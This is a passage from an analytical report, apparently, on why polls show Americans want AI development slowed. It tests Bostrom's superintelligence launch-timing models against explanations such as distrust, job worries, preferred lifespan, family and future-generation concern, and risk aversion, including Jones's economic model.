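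Differences by age support this view less well. Among people born before 1946, 19% said AI's leaders did not represent their interests and 76% did not know enough to answer. The share who said they were not represented was 43% among baby boomers and 56% among millennials. If distrust were the main source of caution, millennials should be more cautious than boomers, but in the Axios Harris poll they were much less cautious.

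Distrust also gives people a reason for delay that Bostrom's basic models leave out. In those models, waiting makes the launch safer, but a society could also use the time to decide who will get the treatments. Suppose someone with 40 years left expects to miss out, and a law raises their benefit probability from 1% to 2%. A successful launch would then be worth 67 expected years to them instead of 54. They would gain as much from safety work that cut the catastrophe probability from 50% to about 37%. Someone who already has an even chance of benefiting would gain very little from another percentage point. So people who feel excluded have a selfish reason to want rules before the launch, if they trust somebody to write good ones.

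### Jobs

Worry about jobs also affects the calculation, because a launch could make life worse for people who don't share in its benefits. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Quinnipiac recorded a sharper rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Semafor reports that the figure in the Bentley–Gallup survey was nearly eight in ten.

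Fewer people fear for their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% were not concerned at all. Annenberg found that 41% of workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours, but its question was broader and would naturally get a higher figure. A large minority of workers therefore fear that they will be in the case where missing out makes life 20% worse, while the majority expects this to happen mainly to other people.

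YouGov found the same contrast between personal and national expectations. In its poll around the end of May, 37% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 35% a negative one, but only 17% expected mostly positive effects on the economy, while 41% expected mostly negative ones. Quinnipiac's September results were more negative about personal effects, with 34% thinking AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives and 53% thinking it would do more harm than good. Quinnipiac's question offered only those two answers, whereas some of YouGov's respondents expected no effect on themselves. Part of the difference may therefore come from people who think AI hardly matters to them but called it harmful when they had to choose.

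A worker who fears unemployment should still accept some risk in the launch-or-never test unless they think their chance of benefiting is very low. In the earlier figures, when that chance is 10%, a 20% fall in quality of life for those who miss out changes almost nothing. Job worries become a decisive reason to oppose a launch only for someone who also puts the chance of a much longer life well under 1%. Many people may do so. In a YouGov poll in May, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes concern about economic fairness as central to that pessimism. People who fear for their jobs and doubt they will benefit would expect faster AI to take away their income sooner without giving them access to the new medicine.

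If most of the public reasoned like this, however, more people would want AI stopped altogether, because even a perfectly safe launch is not worth it for someone whose chance of benefiting is below the break-even point of 0.6%. Yet most respondents who are offered both options prefer slowing down to stopping. Either they think their chance of benefiting is higher than 0.6%, or they are thinking about current AI, which they can use at work next week, rather than a launch that changes everything.

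### Living to 90

Some people would decline the treatments even if they believed in them and expected to receive them. When Pew asked Americans in 2013 whether they personally would want to slow their ageing and live to at least 120, 56% said no and 38% said yes. Interest was lower among adults aged 50 and over (34%) than among younger adults (42%). Men were more interested than women, and Black and Hispanic Americans were more interested than white Americans. About half (51%) thought such treatments would be bad for society.

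Pew also asked people how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90 years, about 11 years more than life expectancy at the time (WTKR, *Would you like to live to 120?*, 2013), and 69% gave an age between 79 and 100. Only 9% wanted to live past 100 (Sagon, *Who Wants to Live to 120?*, 2013). These answers are thirteen years old, from a time when few people had thought about AI doing medical research. But if Americans still hold similar views, most of them don't want 1,400 years of life.

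In the models, a limit on how long a person wants to live nearly removes the difference between young and old. Suppose years up to the age of 90 count in full and later years count for nothing. Without a launch, an American aged 80 can expect to live about 7 of the 10 years before 90. A 40-year-old can expect about 40 of the remaining 50, and a 20-year-old between 58 and 59 of the remaining 70. A successful launch would give each of them nearly all of the years before 90, so no one can gain more than about ten years.

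| Age | Highest acceptable risk if years count up to 90 | If they count up to 120 | If they always count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 40% | 96% |
| 40 | 20% | 50% | 97% |
| 80 | 28% | 78% | 99% |

These rough figures for the launch-or-never test assume that the person is certain to benefit. In the column for 90, the three limits are low and fairly close together. The 80-year-old still accepts the most risk, but a modest difference in beliefs could reverse that. For example, if the treatments took ten years to arrive, an 80-year-old who wanted to live to 90 would gain nothing from them, while a 40-year-old would keep most of the benefit. A preference for a long but normal life therefore fits the polls by age better than disbelief or distrust does. People with this preference would be cautious at every age, and older people would be only slightly more inclined to want speed.

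If a launch also made life so much better that each year after it was worth twice as much as a year now, the limits in the column for 90 would rise to around 60% at all three ages. People who want no more than 90 years could then still have a selfish reason to gamble, but the old would have no more reason than the young to want a launch soon.

The "full cup" view, which Bostrom rejects, is a more radical version of this preference because it sets the limit at about seventy years. He distinguishes it from the better-known "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which holds that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan and that people who would otherwise fall short of it should have priority for treatment. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, while the full cup limit would stay at about seventy.

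The view favours a later launch because the young have more to lose than the old. Bostrom adds that the case for waiting is even stronger if a planner also gives priority to whoever is worse off, because the young are not yet sure of living seventy years and so get extra weight.

Few Americans seem to hold this view in its strict form, since the median ideal lifespan in Pew's figures is 90, not 70. They seem to start from a normal lifespan and want somewhat more, which is closer to the reasoning behind a fair innings. If so, their ideal would probably rise as lifespans did. Someone who grew up expecting to die at 60 might have named 70, and people who lived among healthy 150-year-olds might consider death at 90 early.

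Bostrom's main reply, that people confuse a long life with old age as it is now, may apply to Pew's respondents too. He asks readers to imagine full health and youthful energy, with friends and family who also expect to live for a long time. Pew asked about slower ageing and several more decades of life without mentioning health, so a respondent could easily have pictured thirty more years in a nursing home. Respondents were also much more likely to say that most people would want the treatments (68%) than that they would themselves. Some may have attributed to others a wish they were reluctant to admit.

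His second reply relies on the study of hospital patients over 80 that Tsevat and colleagues published in 1998. Most of the patients would not give up more than a month of a year of life for excellent health, so they in effect rated their present lives as at least eleven-twelfths as good as life in excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more time than they were willing to. Bostrom reports that a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

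These two replies are less consistent than Bostrom suggests. If old age is so unpleasant that people don't want more of it, the patients should have been eager to trade time for health, but they were not. The most plausible way to reconcile the replies is that younger people turn down extra years because they overestimate how bad old age feels, as the patients' representatives did. But Pew found that people over 50, who are closer to old age, were less interested in living to 120 than younger people were. Perhaps people of any age very much want to live another year without particularly wanting to live another hundred.

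Whether or not a very long life is valuable, not wanting one can still explain some people's poll answers, because a person may not want another century now even if she would be glad of it once she had it. But it can't explain everyone's answers. In 2013, 38% of Americans wanted to live to at least 120, and in this year's polls between 1% and 8% think that AI is developing too slowly. If attitudes to long life have not changed much, at least 30% of the public want to live that long but don't think AI is developing too slowly.

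Disbelief and distrust could explain why many people who want to live much longer do not want faster AI. Of the people who told Pew that they wanted the treatments, 39% expected the average American to live to 120 by 2050, so about 15% of the public both wanted a very long life and expected it to become normal. If two-thirds of that group thought that only the wealthy would get the treatments, as in the public overall, about 5% would remain, which is close to the share who now want faster AI. The match is partly luck, because the calculation combines answers from 2013 and 2026 and assumes that the beliefs are independent. It also counts only people who think that they will probably benefit. In the model, a person with a one-in-ten chance of benefiting has nearly as much reason to accept the risk as a person who is sure to benefit. The other 33% of the public who wanted to live to 120 could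 therefore ignore that chance only if they thought it was tiny or were unwilling to risk their current lives for it.

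## The view that people care about more than their own lifespan

Someone who would like to live to 120 may still want AI to slow down because she is thinking of other people. Poll questions about pace concern AI in general, not the respondent's own future. Many people probably answer them as parents or citizens, just as people without children in school still have opinions about how schools should teach.

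At least four motives of this kind could make a person want a later launch. A person may love children and grandchildren who are already alive, or care about people who will be born later. A person may also want humanity to continue, and think its end would be terrible even if it shortened nobody's life. And some people want to go on living in a world they understand and help to govern.

The models treat these motives differently. A grandchild's years count toward the total for everyone now living, but not toward the grandmother's own prudential interest. People not yet born count only on the impersonal view. The wish for humanity to continue need not be about anyone's welfare. The wish to understand and govern the world has little to do with the probability of catastrophe. Someone with that wish could want a delay even if the launch were perfectly safe, since a superintelligence that harmed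 nobody might still take over decisions that people want to make themselves.

### What a count of life-years leaves out

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection when Bostrom posted his paper to the online forum LessWrong. Kulveit thought the paper combined the person-affecting view with a very narrow idea of what is good for people. He wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to "live in a world which they understand". He added that in the comparison with surgery, a planner's calculation replaces the patient's wishes.

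Bostrom agreed that people care about more than their own lifespan. He had discussed concern for relatives in the paper, and he thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had left for later. He replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds. Most people already use devices and depend on institutions they could not explain. He also said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, based on their own wishes, but can still use an analysis of the risks.

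The reply about understanding is good, but it does not address governing. A voter who does not know how a power station works can still help vote out the government that licensed it. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very important to keep AI under human control, which better explanations from a superintelligence would not achieve.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly, comparing the paper's standpoint to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die for it, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Both points go too far. The person-affecting view gives a stranger's life as much weight as one's own. In the launch-or-never test, a person with 40 years left should refuse any gamble with less than about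 a 3% chance of success.

Another participant in the discussion suggested a way to include Kulveit's values. If a choice should be judged by what existing people want, and many of them want humanity to survive, a person-affecting calculation can count that wish. The best wait would then be longer, even though the calculation would still give no weight to the interests of the unborn. Bostrom's models leave the wish out because they measure only how long and how well people live.

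### A grandmother and her grandson

Bostrom considers people who care about others now alive. He writes that an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of grandchildren, but that young people also love their parents and grandparents and might accept an earlier one for them. He concludes that concern for relatives "might total up to roughly a wash". He is also unsure whether friendship would favor an earlier or a later launch, because the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not yet made many.

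His models can be used to test this. Suppose a 75-year-old woman has 12 years left and her 20-year-old grandson has 60. As before, a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is about 15 months for her if she cares only about her own years, and almost 13 years for him if he cares only about his. If she gives his expected years the same weight as her own, the launch date that maximizes their combined expected years is about five years away.

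Waiting five years instead of 15 months lowers the grandmother's life expectancy by about 58 years and raises her grandson's by about 143. If she had four such grandchildren and gave each the same weight as herself, she would want to wait between nine and ten years. These figures assume constant death rates, and realistic rates would make the waits longer.

The grandson's side of the example supports Bostrom. If he gives his grandmother's years the same weight as his own, he is maximising the same total as she is and also wants to wait five years. This shortens his preferred wait by nearly eight years, while hers lengthens by less than four. Mutual concern therefore reduces the average of their preferred waits from seven years to five. If only the grandmother cares about the other, the average rises to about nine years.

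Whether concern for family cancels out depends on whether the old care more about the young than the young care about the old. Many parents would say they love their children more than their children love them, but neither Bostrom nor his critics offer any measurements. Bostrom adds that if a planner gives priority to people who are worse off, and counts the old among them because they have little time left, then the people the old love get some of that extra weight. Those people are mostly younger, so the best launch date would be slightly later. He calls this effect subtle and second-order.

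His argument also concerns the best date for the whole population, whereas polls survey only adults. They include adults who would want a slower launch for the sake of a ten-year-old, but not a ten-year-old who would want a faster one for the sake of a sick grandfather. Polls therefore record more of the family concern that favours delay than of the family concern that favours speed.

Concern for relatives could also explain why most polls don't show the age gradient that self-interest predicts. If old and young people all cared about each other as much as about themselves, they would want similar dates, and Pew's February survey did find almost no difference by age. Polls in which older people are more cautious than younger ones are harder to explain. If the grandmother and her grandson agree about the risk, she wants a longer wait than he does only when she gives his years more weight relative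 to hers than he does, as some grandparents surely do.

### Caring what happens after one's death

Häggström points out that the argument about relatives covers only people alive today. He cares about future generations, and nothing in the calculation offsets that concern, because people who do not exist yet cannot want an earlier launch for his sake.

Even modest concern for future generations can greatly delay the recommended launch date. One LessWrong commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's basic timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the probability of catastrophe at launch from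 nearly 19% to about 6%. The same sacrifice delayed launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table, and by ten to twenty years in many of them.

The commenter called the method crude, and it does exaggerate the effect in some cases. It finds the longest delay that people could tolerate, even if the benefits don't justify the sacrifice, as when safety work makes no progress and the delay achieves nothing.

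A more direct method adds humanity's survival to the timing model as something a person values. Suppose the grandmother and her grandson each care as much about humanity surviving the launch as about getting another 1,400 years themselves. The value she places on humanity's survival does not depend on her living to see the launch. If she dies during the wait, she loses the long life, but a safer launch still makes humanity more likely to survive.

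| Person | Best wait, counting only own years | Counting both people's years equally | Counting own years and humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, 12 years left | 1.3 years | 5 years | 8.5 years |
| Grandson, 60 years left | 13 years | 5 years | 20 years |

Caring about each other brings the two dates together, while caring about humanity delays both by seven or eight years and barely changes the gap between them. Concern for humanity could therefore help to explain why majorities of every age want caution, but not why the old are at least as cautious as the young in most polls. Concern for relatives could help to explain that age pattern but may do little to make the public as a whole more cautious, so an explanation based on what people care about probably needs both.

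### Killing 97% of people for certain

Another objection in the discussion starts from Bostrom's footnote 21, which allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected fraction of people killed. The commenter who reprogrammed the timing model applied this to the 97% limit in the launch-or-never test and compared two offers. The first is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% get 1,400 years.

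Both offers pass the test with the same score, because each gives every person the same 3% chance of a very long life. The commenter thinks nearly everyone would find the second offer morally abhorrent. But someone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is even worse, because it almost certainly leaves nobody alive, while the second leaves about 240 million people who can have descendants.

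The commenter also tried to rule out other reasons for preferring the first offer. If the second seems unfair, a lottery could choose the survivors. If it would split up families, the lottery could choose whole groups of relatives and friends. Any other benefits of superintelligence could go to the survivors too.

Bostrom answered that the test was meant to show only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. His later models account for some of this. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. And a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to.

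The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. Under the basic timing model, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly safety progress, the optimal time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%. By the commenter's reasoning, launching then is worse than killing 32% of people to give the rest a longer life.

This reply is correct about the arithmetic, but its moral argument has a gap. The second offer is abhorrent largely because some people die so that others can benefit, whereas in the first everyone faces the same outcome. So a person could consistently object to the second offer more than the first. The objection is much stronger against someone who wants humanity to continue, because that person has an independent reason to think extinction is worse than the death of 97% of people. How many people think so is an empirical question.

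### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined how people judge human extinction compared with a catastrophe that some people survive. The 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. In the main experiments, participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit had devised an earlier version of this comparison, with 99% dead in the second outcome, and thought the difference between the second and third was by far the greater. When the researchers asked the question without added information, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him.

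On its face, this result favours Bostrom's way of counting. In a model that counts only people now alive, the first step is four times as bad as the second, and most of the study's participants also thought the first step was worse. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion cited the study for this reason, against Habryka's claim that people care strongly about the future of humanity.

But the question detects only very strong concern for humanity's future. The first step kills 80% of people. The second kills the remaining 20% and ends humanity, so it is worse only if ending humanity is worse than killing another 60% of everyone alive. Someone who thought humanity's future was worth as much as four billion lives would still say that the first step was worse, but would want a much later launch than Bostrom's basic models recommend.

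More participants also found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, or when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. Most did when told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. A respondent with a few seconds to answer a question about the pace of AI is unlikely to think much about distant descendants.

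In a later series of studies in the United States and China, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction but saw it as one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention deserved to be the highest priority. This fits the poll for *The Argument*, in which far more voters thought AI was likely to end humanity than named AI as a top issue.

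### Concern for people not yet born

Surveys about saving lives in the future give conflicting results. In the early 1990s Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked thousands of American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save them later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving about 45 people in a hundred years. But in 2003 Shane Frederick showed that such results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In many of the formats Frederick tried, respondents showed no preference for the present generation. Some people may choose the earlier programme because they doubt that the later one will work, or expect medicine to have solved the problem by then.

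Cropper and colleagues also found that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. This preference for the young is much stronger than the difference in remaining years would justify, since a 20-year-old has less than three times as many years left. An older person who shared this preference would want AI delayed for the sake of young people in general, even if she had no grandchildren.

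Participants on LessWrong disagreed about whether people's behaviour shows that they care about more than their own lifespan. Habryka noted that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone then alive lived happily until they died. Others replied that birth rates are falling and that political debate is nearly always about people now alive. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on such long-term problems, and may harm future generations overall by leaving them large debts.

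In a Fox News (2025) survey of registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 71% were extremely or very concerned about the federal budget deficit and 58% about climate change, compared with 90% about inflation and high prices. Voters may worry about the deficit and the climate partly for themselves, so those two figures are at best an upper limit on concern for people not yet born.

Most of this evidence shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but Habryka never claimed that they care equally. The dispute about the models is over whether people have a smaller amount of concern, since a willingness to give up a tenth of a very long life was enough to lengthen the wait from eight months to 11 years. Falling birth rates don't show that people lack that much concern, because a couple who want one child instead of three may still want that child to have a future.

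### Parents and people without children

If people answer as parents, those with children should be more cautious than those without, but the timing model predicts only a modest difference. With a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress, a 40-year-old who considers only her own lifespan wants to wait a little over nine years. If she gives equal weight to a ten-year-old child with 70 years left, she wants to wait between eleven and twelve years. If she also has a parent with 15 years left and cares equally about all three, she wants to wait less than eight years. With two children and one such parent, she wants to wait about nine years, almost the same as for herself alone.

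A wish for humanity to continue would not clearly make parents more cautious than other people, and people without children may care just as much about their country or about science. If parents turned out to be no more cautious than others, that would be evidence against love for one's own children as a major cause of the poll results, but little evidence about the other motives.

The closest published evidence is a December 2025 Fox News poll question about whether AI development should be careful or rapid. Balara reports that mothers were among the groups more likely to support a slower pace and that fathers were more likely to favour rapid development, though majorities of both wanted caution. Balara gives no percentages for either group.

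The prediction holds for mothers but not for fathers. If having children made people cautious, fathers should be cautious too, but Balara lists them, along with men in general, among the groups more favourable to speed. Women in general also preferred a slower pace, so the gap between mothers and fathers may mostly reflect a difference between women and men. Showing whether having children made a difference would require comparing fathers with other men of the same age.

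Experience with AI could also explain the gap. In January 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI had helped or harmed them personally. Fathers were among the most likely to say it had helped (46%, compared with 26% of all voters), and mothers were among the most likely to say it had harmed them (29%, compared with 20%). Men under 45 were almost as positive as fathers, at 43%, which suggests being a younger man matters more than being a father. Mothers who think AI has harmed them have a reason to want slower development apart from concern for their children's future.

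The gap may also be partly due to chance. Fox News reports results for a subgroup only if it has at least 100 people. With two groups of that size, each about 80% in favour of caution, sampling error could easily produce a difference of up to 11 points.

Grandparents would be a better test, because they personally have the most to gain from speed but, if they love their grandchildren, also have a strong reason to give it up. None of the polls described here reports grandparents' answers separately, and results for everyone over 65 cannot show how much grandchildren matter.

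## The view that people refuse large gambles with their lives

Bostrom describes a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining years if it lands heads and kills them at once if it lands tails. For someone with 40 years left, the bet is fair, since an even chance of 80 years averages 40. Few people would take it, and he thinks people might still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

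Someone who refuses may believe that the new medicine will work and will reach her, and she may be thinking only of herself. But she won't risk the life she has for a chance at a longer one. Launching superintelligence is the same kind of bet with a bigger prize, so this reluctance could explain why people want AI to slow down even if they expect the benefits and aren't thinking of their grandchildren.

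### How much curvature it takes

Economists represent this reluctance by letting extra years count for less the more years a person already expects. The usual formula, constant relative risk aversion, values L years of life at

L^(1 − g)/(1 − g),

where g is the curvature. At g = 0 every year counts the same. As g rises towards 1, extra years add less and less. The word "relative" means that only proportions matter. At g = 0.26, the value that Bostrom uses, a person would accept up to a 40% risk of death to go from 10 years to 20, and the same risk to go from 40 to 80.

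In the launch-or-never test, where a person with 40 years left could gain 1,400, a launch with catastrophe probability x is now worth it if

(1 − x) × 1,400^(1 − g) > 40^(1 − g),

which is the same as

x < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − g).

With no curvature the limit is 97%, as before. It falls to 93% at g = 0.26, 83% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.9. A limit of 5% requires a curvature of about 0.99. At g = 1 the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so a person would refuse any risk. These limits, and the others for this test below, are this report's calculations, because Bostrom applies curvature only to the choice of launch date.

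Refusing the coin flip is weak evidence of strong curvature. Anyone with a g above zero would refuse it, and a person with a g of just 0.02 would refuse it even with the extra year added. Someone with a g of 0.26 would take the bet if heads brought 102 years instead of 80. Only a person with a g above 0.8 would refuse an even chance of 1,400 years.

### Discounting does much of the work

Many people also care less about distant years. With a yearly discount of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. An average of 40 more years is then worth 18 of today's years, and an average of 1,400 is worth only 33. The longer life is therefore worth less than twice what the person already has, instead of 35 times as much.

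| Yearly discount | Highest acceptable risk with no curvature | With g = 0.26 | With g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 9% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 6% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 4% |

A 3% discount alone lowers the limit by 53 percentage points, compared with four for a curvature of 0.26 alone. With the discount, a 5% limit requires a curvature of about 0.91 instead of 0.99. Much of the apparent fear of a gamble could therefore be indifference to the distant future.

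People may discount the future far more steeply than 3% a year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which the average adult's discount rate was about 33% a year, and adds that people are less patient about health than about money. At that rate, the limit is about 7% with no curvature. But the experimental estimates vary enormously, and macroeconomic models, which have to match how much whole societies save, use rates of around 5%. A person who discounted her life at 33% a year would also see little point in giving up smoking to avoid cancer in twenty years.

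Discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants a better life sooner. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, a 3% discount shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7 if life after the launch is twice as good as life now.

One kind of impatience favours delay at every date. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. He says a constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this. People who felt this way about superintelligence might agree that someone should launch it eventually, yet want to postpone the launch each time the day came. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement, but the attitude fits the many respondents who want AI slowed but not stopped.

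### Stretching 0.26 to 1,400 years

The 0.26 figure comes from health economics. Researchers who ask people to choose between shorter and longer lives usually find that the value of a lifespan is roughly proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Curvature is one minus that power, which gives a range of 0.15 to 0.35. Bostrom uses the ends of that range as his low and high values and 0.26 as his middle one. Even at 0.35, the undiscounted limit is still 90%. He concludes that substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the picture, which is true within the range he tests.

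These studies cover lives of ordinary length, and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400. Two curves that agree closely over a few decades can diverge over centuries. As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential curve, which levels off where the power curve keeps rising. If this curve has the same relative curvature of 0.26 at 40 years, even an endless life is worth no more than about 154 years counted at full value. The limit in the launch-or-never test then falls considerably, from 93% to 77%. The data cannot show which curve is right, but both limits are far above 5%.

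Very strong curvature has odd consequences for ordinary choices. Because the formula depends only on proportions, someone who prefers 40 years to a 95% chance of 1,400 must also prefer 14 months to a 95% chance of 40 years. Hardly anyone with 14 months to live would refuse an operation that offered 40 years and had a 5% death rate. Adding a 3% discount rate makes the preference less strange, but the person would still choose about 15 more years on average over a 95% chance of 40.

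If people do refuse a 5% risk of death for 1,400 years of life, constant relative risk aversion is probably the wrong description of them. A utility curve that is fairly straight up to a normal lifespan and almost flat beyond it would describe them better. On any curve, refusing that risk means valuing all the extra centuries at no more than about a nineteenth of the 40 years one already expects. People who value them so little are hard to distinguish from people who don't want a very long life, such as those who told Pew they would like to live to about 90.

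### Waiting is a gamble too

Curvature has less effect on the best launch date than on the launch-or-never test. In the case above, without discounting, the best wait under Bostrom's formula rises from 9.4 years to about 11.7 at a curvature of 0.26, and to about 20 at 0.9. But the formula averages a person's years over the ordinary risk of death before it applies the curvature. It therefore treats the risk of a fatal heart attack during the wait as a small, certain loss of expected years, but the risk of death in the launch as a gamble.

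For a planner this makes some sense, because the number of ordinary deaths in a large population is predictable, whereas a launch kills everyone or no one. It makes less sense for one self-interested person, who loses the same long life whether a heart attack or the launch kills her. If the curvature applies to the years she lives, the best wait is 9.5 years at a curvature of 0.26 and 10.5 years at 0.9. The best date hardly changes because curvature reduces both the value of the long life a successful launch would bring and the harm of missing it by dying of old age, in almost the same proportion.

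Most respondents want superintelligence to be launched later, which is a serious problem for the simplest version of the view that people refuse large gambles with their lives. Risk aversion about one's own lifespan can explain why someone would want superintelligence never to be launched, but it does much less to explain why they would want a delay.

### Gambling for wealth and gambling for years

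A different model has become the standard argument that risk aversion should make society cautious about AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper by a Stanford economist, models how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the first version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for longer is worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, since it is valued at roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

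As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of their utility function. At a curvature of 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction, and at a curvature of 3, after less than two and a half years, with a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, already below the starting threshold of 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

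Jones's curvature concerns how much people consume each year, while Bostrom's concerns how many years they live, so Jones's can exceed 1 without making death infinitely bad. The difference matters in the second version of Jones's model, where the risk comes all at once and a successful AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. The AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

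| Curvature of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones finds that even if AI made everyone infinitely rich immediately, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be only 7.1% at a curvature of 2, because wealth can only make a year of life so good. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports still lower limits from a similar model, in which a planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most about 0.0028% at a curvature of 1.5.

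The ceiling does not apply to longer life because, as Jones puts it, longer life comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Under his discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a person's future by a third, which justifies a risk of up to 25% however little the person cares about money. If the death rate fell as far as it does in Bostrom's models, the acceptable risk would be about 46%.

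Whether Jones's model supports the caution seen in polls therefore depends on what people expect AI to bring. Someone who expects economic growth and better gadgets, and whose curvature is 2 or 3, has good reason to refuse a 5% risk. Someone who expects centuries of extra life does not, unless each added year is worth less to them than the one before. The model's low limits on acceptable risk thus support public caution best when combined with the doubts many Americans have expressed about longevity.

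Jones also points out that, under the model, poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for extra consumption because they gain more from it. This matches Bostrom's prediction, but the polls offer little support for it.

### Risks that other people impose

People judge risks by more than their odds and benefits. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Starr inferred this from the risks society already tolerated, which may reflect habit or a lack of power as much as approval.

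In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked residents of an Oregon city to rate 30 activities and technologies. The residents wanted stricter limits on many risks than society then imposed. Slovic later found that two groups of qualities explained much of how people perceived a hazard. One was dread, which is highest for dangers that are catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other was unfamiliarity, which is highest for dangers that are new and that science understands poorly. Nuclear power scored high on both, and a superintelligence that might kill everyone would presumably score at least as high. Dreaded hazards also tend to be involuntary, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference Starr found comes from the lack of choice.

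Astronauts show how much danger people will accept when they choose it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, reports that NASA accepts up to a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. Astronauts know this and still go, but they are a small group who competed for the job, and they do not expose their neighbours to the same risk.

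Bostrom's heart patient consents to the operation, and so is more like the astronaut than the neighbour. Ordinary people have few ways to refuse the gamble on AI, and one is to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

Many people also judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many participants would not vaccinate a child against a deadly disease if the vaccine itself could kill, even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Later researchers found a weaker effect when they worded the questions differently. Launching advanced AI poses a similar choice. If a launch went wrong, whoever launched the AI would have killed everyone, but few would say that anyone killed the 170,000 people who die each day of causes such as heart disease and cancer while a launch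 is delayed.

The formula for curvature includes none of this, but it is easy to add. Suppose a person regards being killed by the launch as w times as bad as dying an ordinary death and missing the long life. Every limit on acceptable risk is then divided by w. At w = 2, the launch-or-never limit falls from 97% to about 49%, and the best wait in the familiar case rises from 9.4 years to 16. At w = 20, which is large but far below Starr's thousand, the limit is about 5% and the best wait is almost 38 years.

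This version of the view is stronger than the one based on curvature. It implies that people would want a later launch as well as a safer one, because it gives extra weight to deaths from the launch but not to deaths during the wait. It also avoids implying absurd choices about ordinary surgery, since a patient chooses surgery for herself.

### What Australians would accept

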